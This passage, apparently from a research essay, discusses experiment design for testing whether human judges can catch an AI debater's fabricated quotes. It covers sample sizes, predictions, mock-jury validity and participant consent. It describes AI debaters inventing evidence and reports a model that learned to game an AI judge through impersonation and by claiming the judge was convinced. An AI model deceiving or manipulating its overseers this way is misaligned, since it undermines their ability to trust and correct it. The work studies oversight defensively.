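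Judgments of the same story are also not independent, because a mark may help a lot in some debates and hardly at all in others. Suppose everyone reads debates about the same 20 stories, and the mark's benefit averages 10 percentage points with a standard deviation of 15 points from story to story. Even with an unlimited number of judges, the experiment would have only about an 80% chance of detecting a benefit that applies to stories in general. With 29 people per arm the chance would be lower, so the researchers should use more stories, though each judge can still read just 20.

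Studying low fabrication rates also requires more judges. If only one line in 20 is fabricated, a judge who reads 20 lines sees one fabrication on average, so collecting 293 judgments of fabricated lines would take about 293 people, compared with 30 if half the lines were fabricated.

Testing remedies in combination can take fewer participants than comparing separate groups. Sandberg and colleagues planned for at least 288 people to test four remedies in sixteen combinations, or 18 people per combination. For each remedy, half the participants received it and half did not, so everyone helped to test all four. To detect an effect of the same size between four separate groups, they planned for 580 people.

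The core experiment mostly tests differences between effects. An accusation should lower belief in fabricated lines more than in authentic ones. If it lowers belief by 30 points for fabricated lines and 20 for authentic ones, detecting the ten-point gap takes about four times as many judgments as detecting a simple ten-point effect. Sandberg and colleagues point out that a balanced design can test interactions with as much power as main effects. In percentage points, though, this holds only when the gap between two effects is twice the main effect.

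### Five predictions

The thresholds below are judgement calls, and researchers should settle on their own before collecting data.

1. Without marks or accusations, judges will hardly be able to tell an AI debater's best inventions from genuine lines, with a *d′* below 0.5. A *d′* of 1 or more across many stories would refute this.
2. A general warning that some lines are fake will lower belief in authentic and fabricated lines by about the same amount. A clear rise in *d′*, of 0.3 or more, would refute this.
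3. When there is no mark, a false accusation will reduce belief in an authentic line at least half as much as a true accusation reduces belief in a fabricated one. A clearly smaller effect would refute this.
4. If the stated fabrication rate rises from 1% to 20%, judges will reduce the weight of striking and modest lines by similar factors. In the earlier example, the likelihood ratio of a striking line should fall from about 82 to 4.6, while that of a modest one should fall only from 3.7 to 1.9. The prediction fails if judges cut the weight of the striking line several times more.
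5. After the opponent exposes one fabrication, judges will give less weight to the same debater's other lines, even those with a mark showing that they are in the story. The prediction fails if marked lines keep their weight while unmarked ones lose it.

The second prediction has the most direct support, from experiments on deepfake warnings. The third is the least certain, because a truthful accuser may be able to describe what the story really contains, and judges might find that accusation more convincing. Finding no statistically significant difference would not be enough to support the second and fourth predictions, because a small experiment could easily miss a large difference. The researchers have to state in advance how close two effects must be to count as similar.

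### Whether mock-jury results apply to overseers

Critics doubt that mock juries show how real jurors behave, let alone how people supervise AI. Lilley, Mojtahedi and Willmott (2026), in *Intimate partner rape*, list fictional cases, short written summaries and unrepresentative student samples among the usual weaknesses. They tried to improve on this by showing 435 people a re-enactment of a real trial. But realistic materials don't solve every problem. *Stranger Rape or Impromptu Consensual Sex?* acknowledges that its mock jurors knew their verdict would not affect a real defendant. They were also volunteers, whereas most of the British public would rather not serve on a jury.

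The usual reply is that these differences seldom change the results. *The Ecological Validity of Jury Simulations* (Bornstein, 1999) found 26 studies that compared students with other adults, and only five reported an overall difference in verdicts. The medium used to present the trial, such as writing or video, made an overall difference in three of eleven studies, and not always in the same direction. *Admissibility of Prior Sexual History Evidence* cites a newer review that also found negligible differences between student and community samples.

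These counts are reassuring but not conclusive. Chance alone would produce only one or two significant results in 26 tests at the 5% level, so some of the five differences are probably real. Many of the studies may also have been too small to detect a modest difference. More importantly, two groups can convict equally often while responding differently to the evidence. Bornstein also looked for differences of this kind and found them in only two of the 26 studies. In one of these, experienced jurors paid more attention than students to whether an eyewitness had searched through mugshots and whether a weapon was present. Eight other features of the eyewitness evidence affected both groups similarly.

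Bornstein also notes that deliberation and real consequences needed more research, and that no study had varied the participants and the presentation together. *The Impact of Rape Myth Education on Jury Decision-Making*, a systematic review, recommends community samples, re-enacted trials and routine group deliberation. The practical reason it gives for community samples is that policymakers may find results from representative samples more convincing, even if students would behave the same way.

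How well a paid online experiment applies to AI oversight depends on the overseer. Its participants may represent the people companies pay to compare AI answers quite well, since both groups do many short online tasks with little at stake. They would represent a safety auditor much less well, because an auditor has specialist training and a reputation to protect, and may delay a product launch by reporting a problem.

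Overseers also differ from jurors in how much practice and feedback they get, and researchers can test the effects. A juror normally decides one case and never learns the truth. Khan and colleagues' judges went through seven batches of questions over five weeks, followed by a four-week final test without feedback, to limit further learning. Practice might teach overseers to recognise fabrications, but it might also teach them to trust a debater that is usually honest.

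The most direct test would run the core experiment with three groups: online participants who judge a few debates, trained judges who get feedback, and working auditors. If marks and accusations have similar effects in all three groups, the online experiments are a good guide. Bornstein endorses a similar approach for jury research, which is to start with students and short written trials, then repeat the important findings with more representative people and materials. AI judges could help find faults in the materials first, but they should not replace people. In the COVID-19 experiment by Rahman and colleagues, AI judges imitating particular kinds of people were right 78.5% of the time after a debate, compared with 70.1% for the human judges.

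Debaters that adapt to the judge are the hardest part of AI oversight to reproduce. When Kenton and colleagues trained a model against an AI judge without an opposing critic, it learned tricks such as impersonation and writing that the judge was already convinced. The researchers suggest that how quickly the judge gets worse may matter more than how good it is at the start. A single experiment with fixed debates can't measure that decline.

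Researchers could imitate this adaptation with human judges without training a model. In each round, an AI debater would write many fabricated lines, a group of judges would rate them, and the debater would see which ones the judges believed before writing the next set. Each round would use new judges so that practice didn't affect the results. If *d′* fell from 1.5 to 0.3 over five rounds, the first-round result would have greatly overstated how well judges can detect fabrications by a debater that adapts. In some debates, the opponent should adapt too, to show whether it can keep up.

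### Consent and debriefing

These experiments require researchers to show people false information. Participants can still give informed consent if they know beforehand that some statements may be false and that the researchers will explain everything at the end. Liu and colleagues obtained consent but named the specific bias under study only after the verdict, to avoid influencing it. Their university decided the study did not formally count as research on human subjects. Carro and colleagues also obtained consent and had approval from an ethics committee at the University of Buenos Aires.

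A consent form that mentions fabricated evidence is a general warning and could make all the judges more suspicious, so every group should see the same wording. An experiment on unwarned judges would have to leave fabrication out of the form, and an ethics committee would need to decide whether the result justifies withholding that information.

Fictional stories reduce the risk of harm because a false belief about an imaginary captain doesn't affect anyone's health or vote. They are especially suitable for studies in which trained judges work for several weeks, since the researchers can't reveal the fabrications until the end. If the topic is real, such as vaccines, the debriefing should correct each false claim, and the researchers should check some days later whether the correction has lasted.

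A good debriefing lists the exact lines that were fabricated and the accusations that were false. Saying only that "some evidence was invented" could leave people doubting the genuine lines too. Participants should then be able to withdraw their answers. Once debriefed, they can't take part again as if they knew nothing. Sandberg and colleagues barred people in their first study from joining the second.

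Experiments in audits of real systems need extra protections for participants, because employees may find it hard to refuse to take part. Auditors should know that their employer sometimes plants test records, even if they don't know when. The employer should not discipline anyone for missing a single test record.
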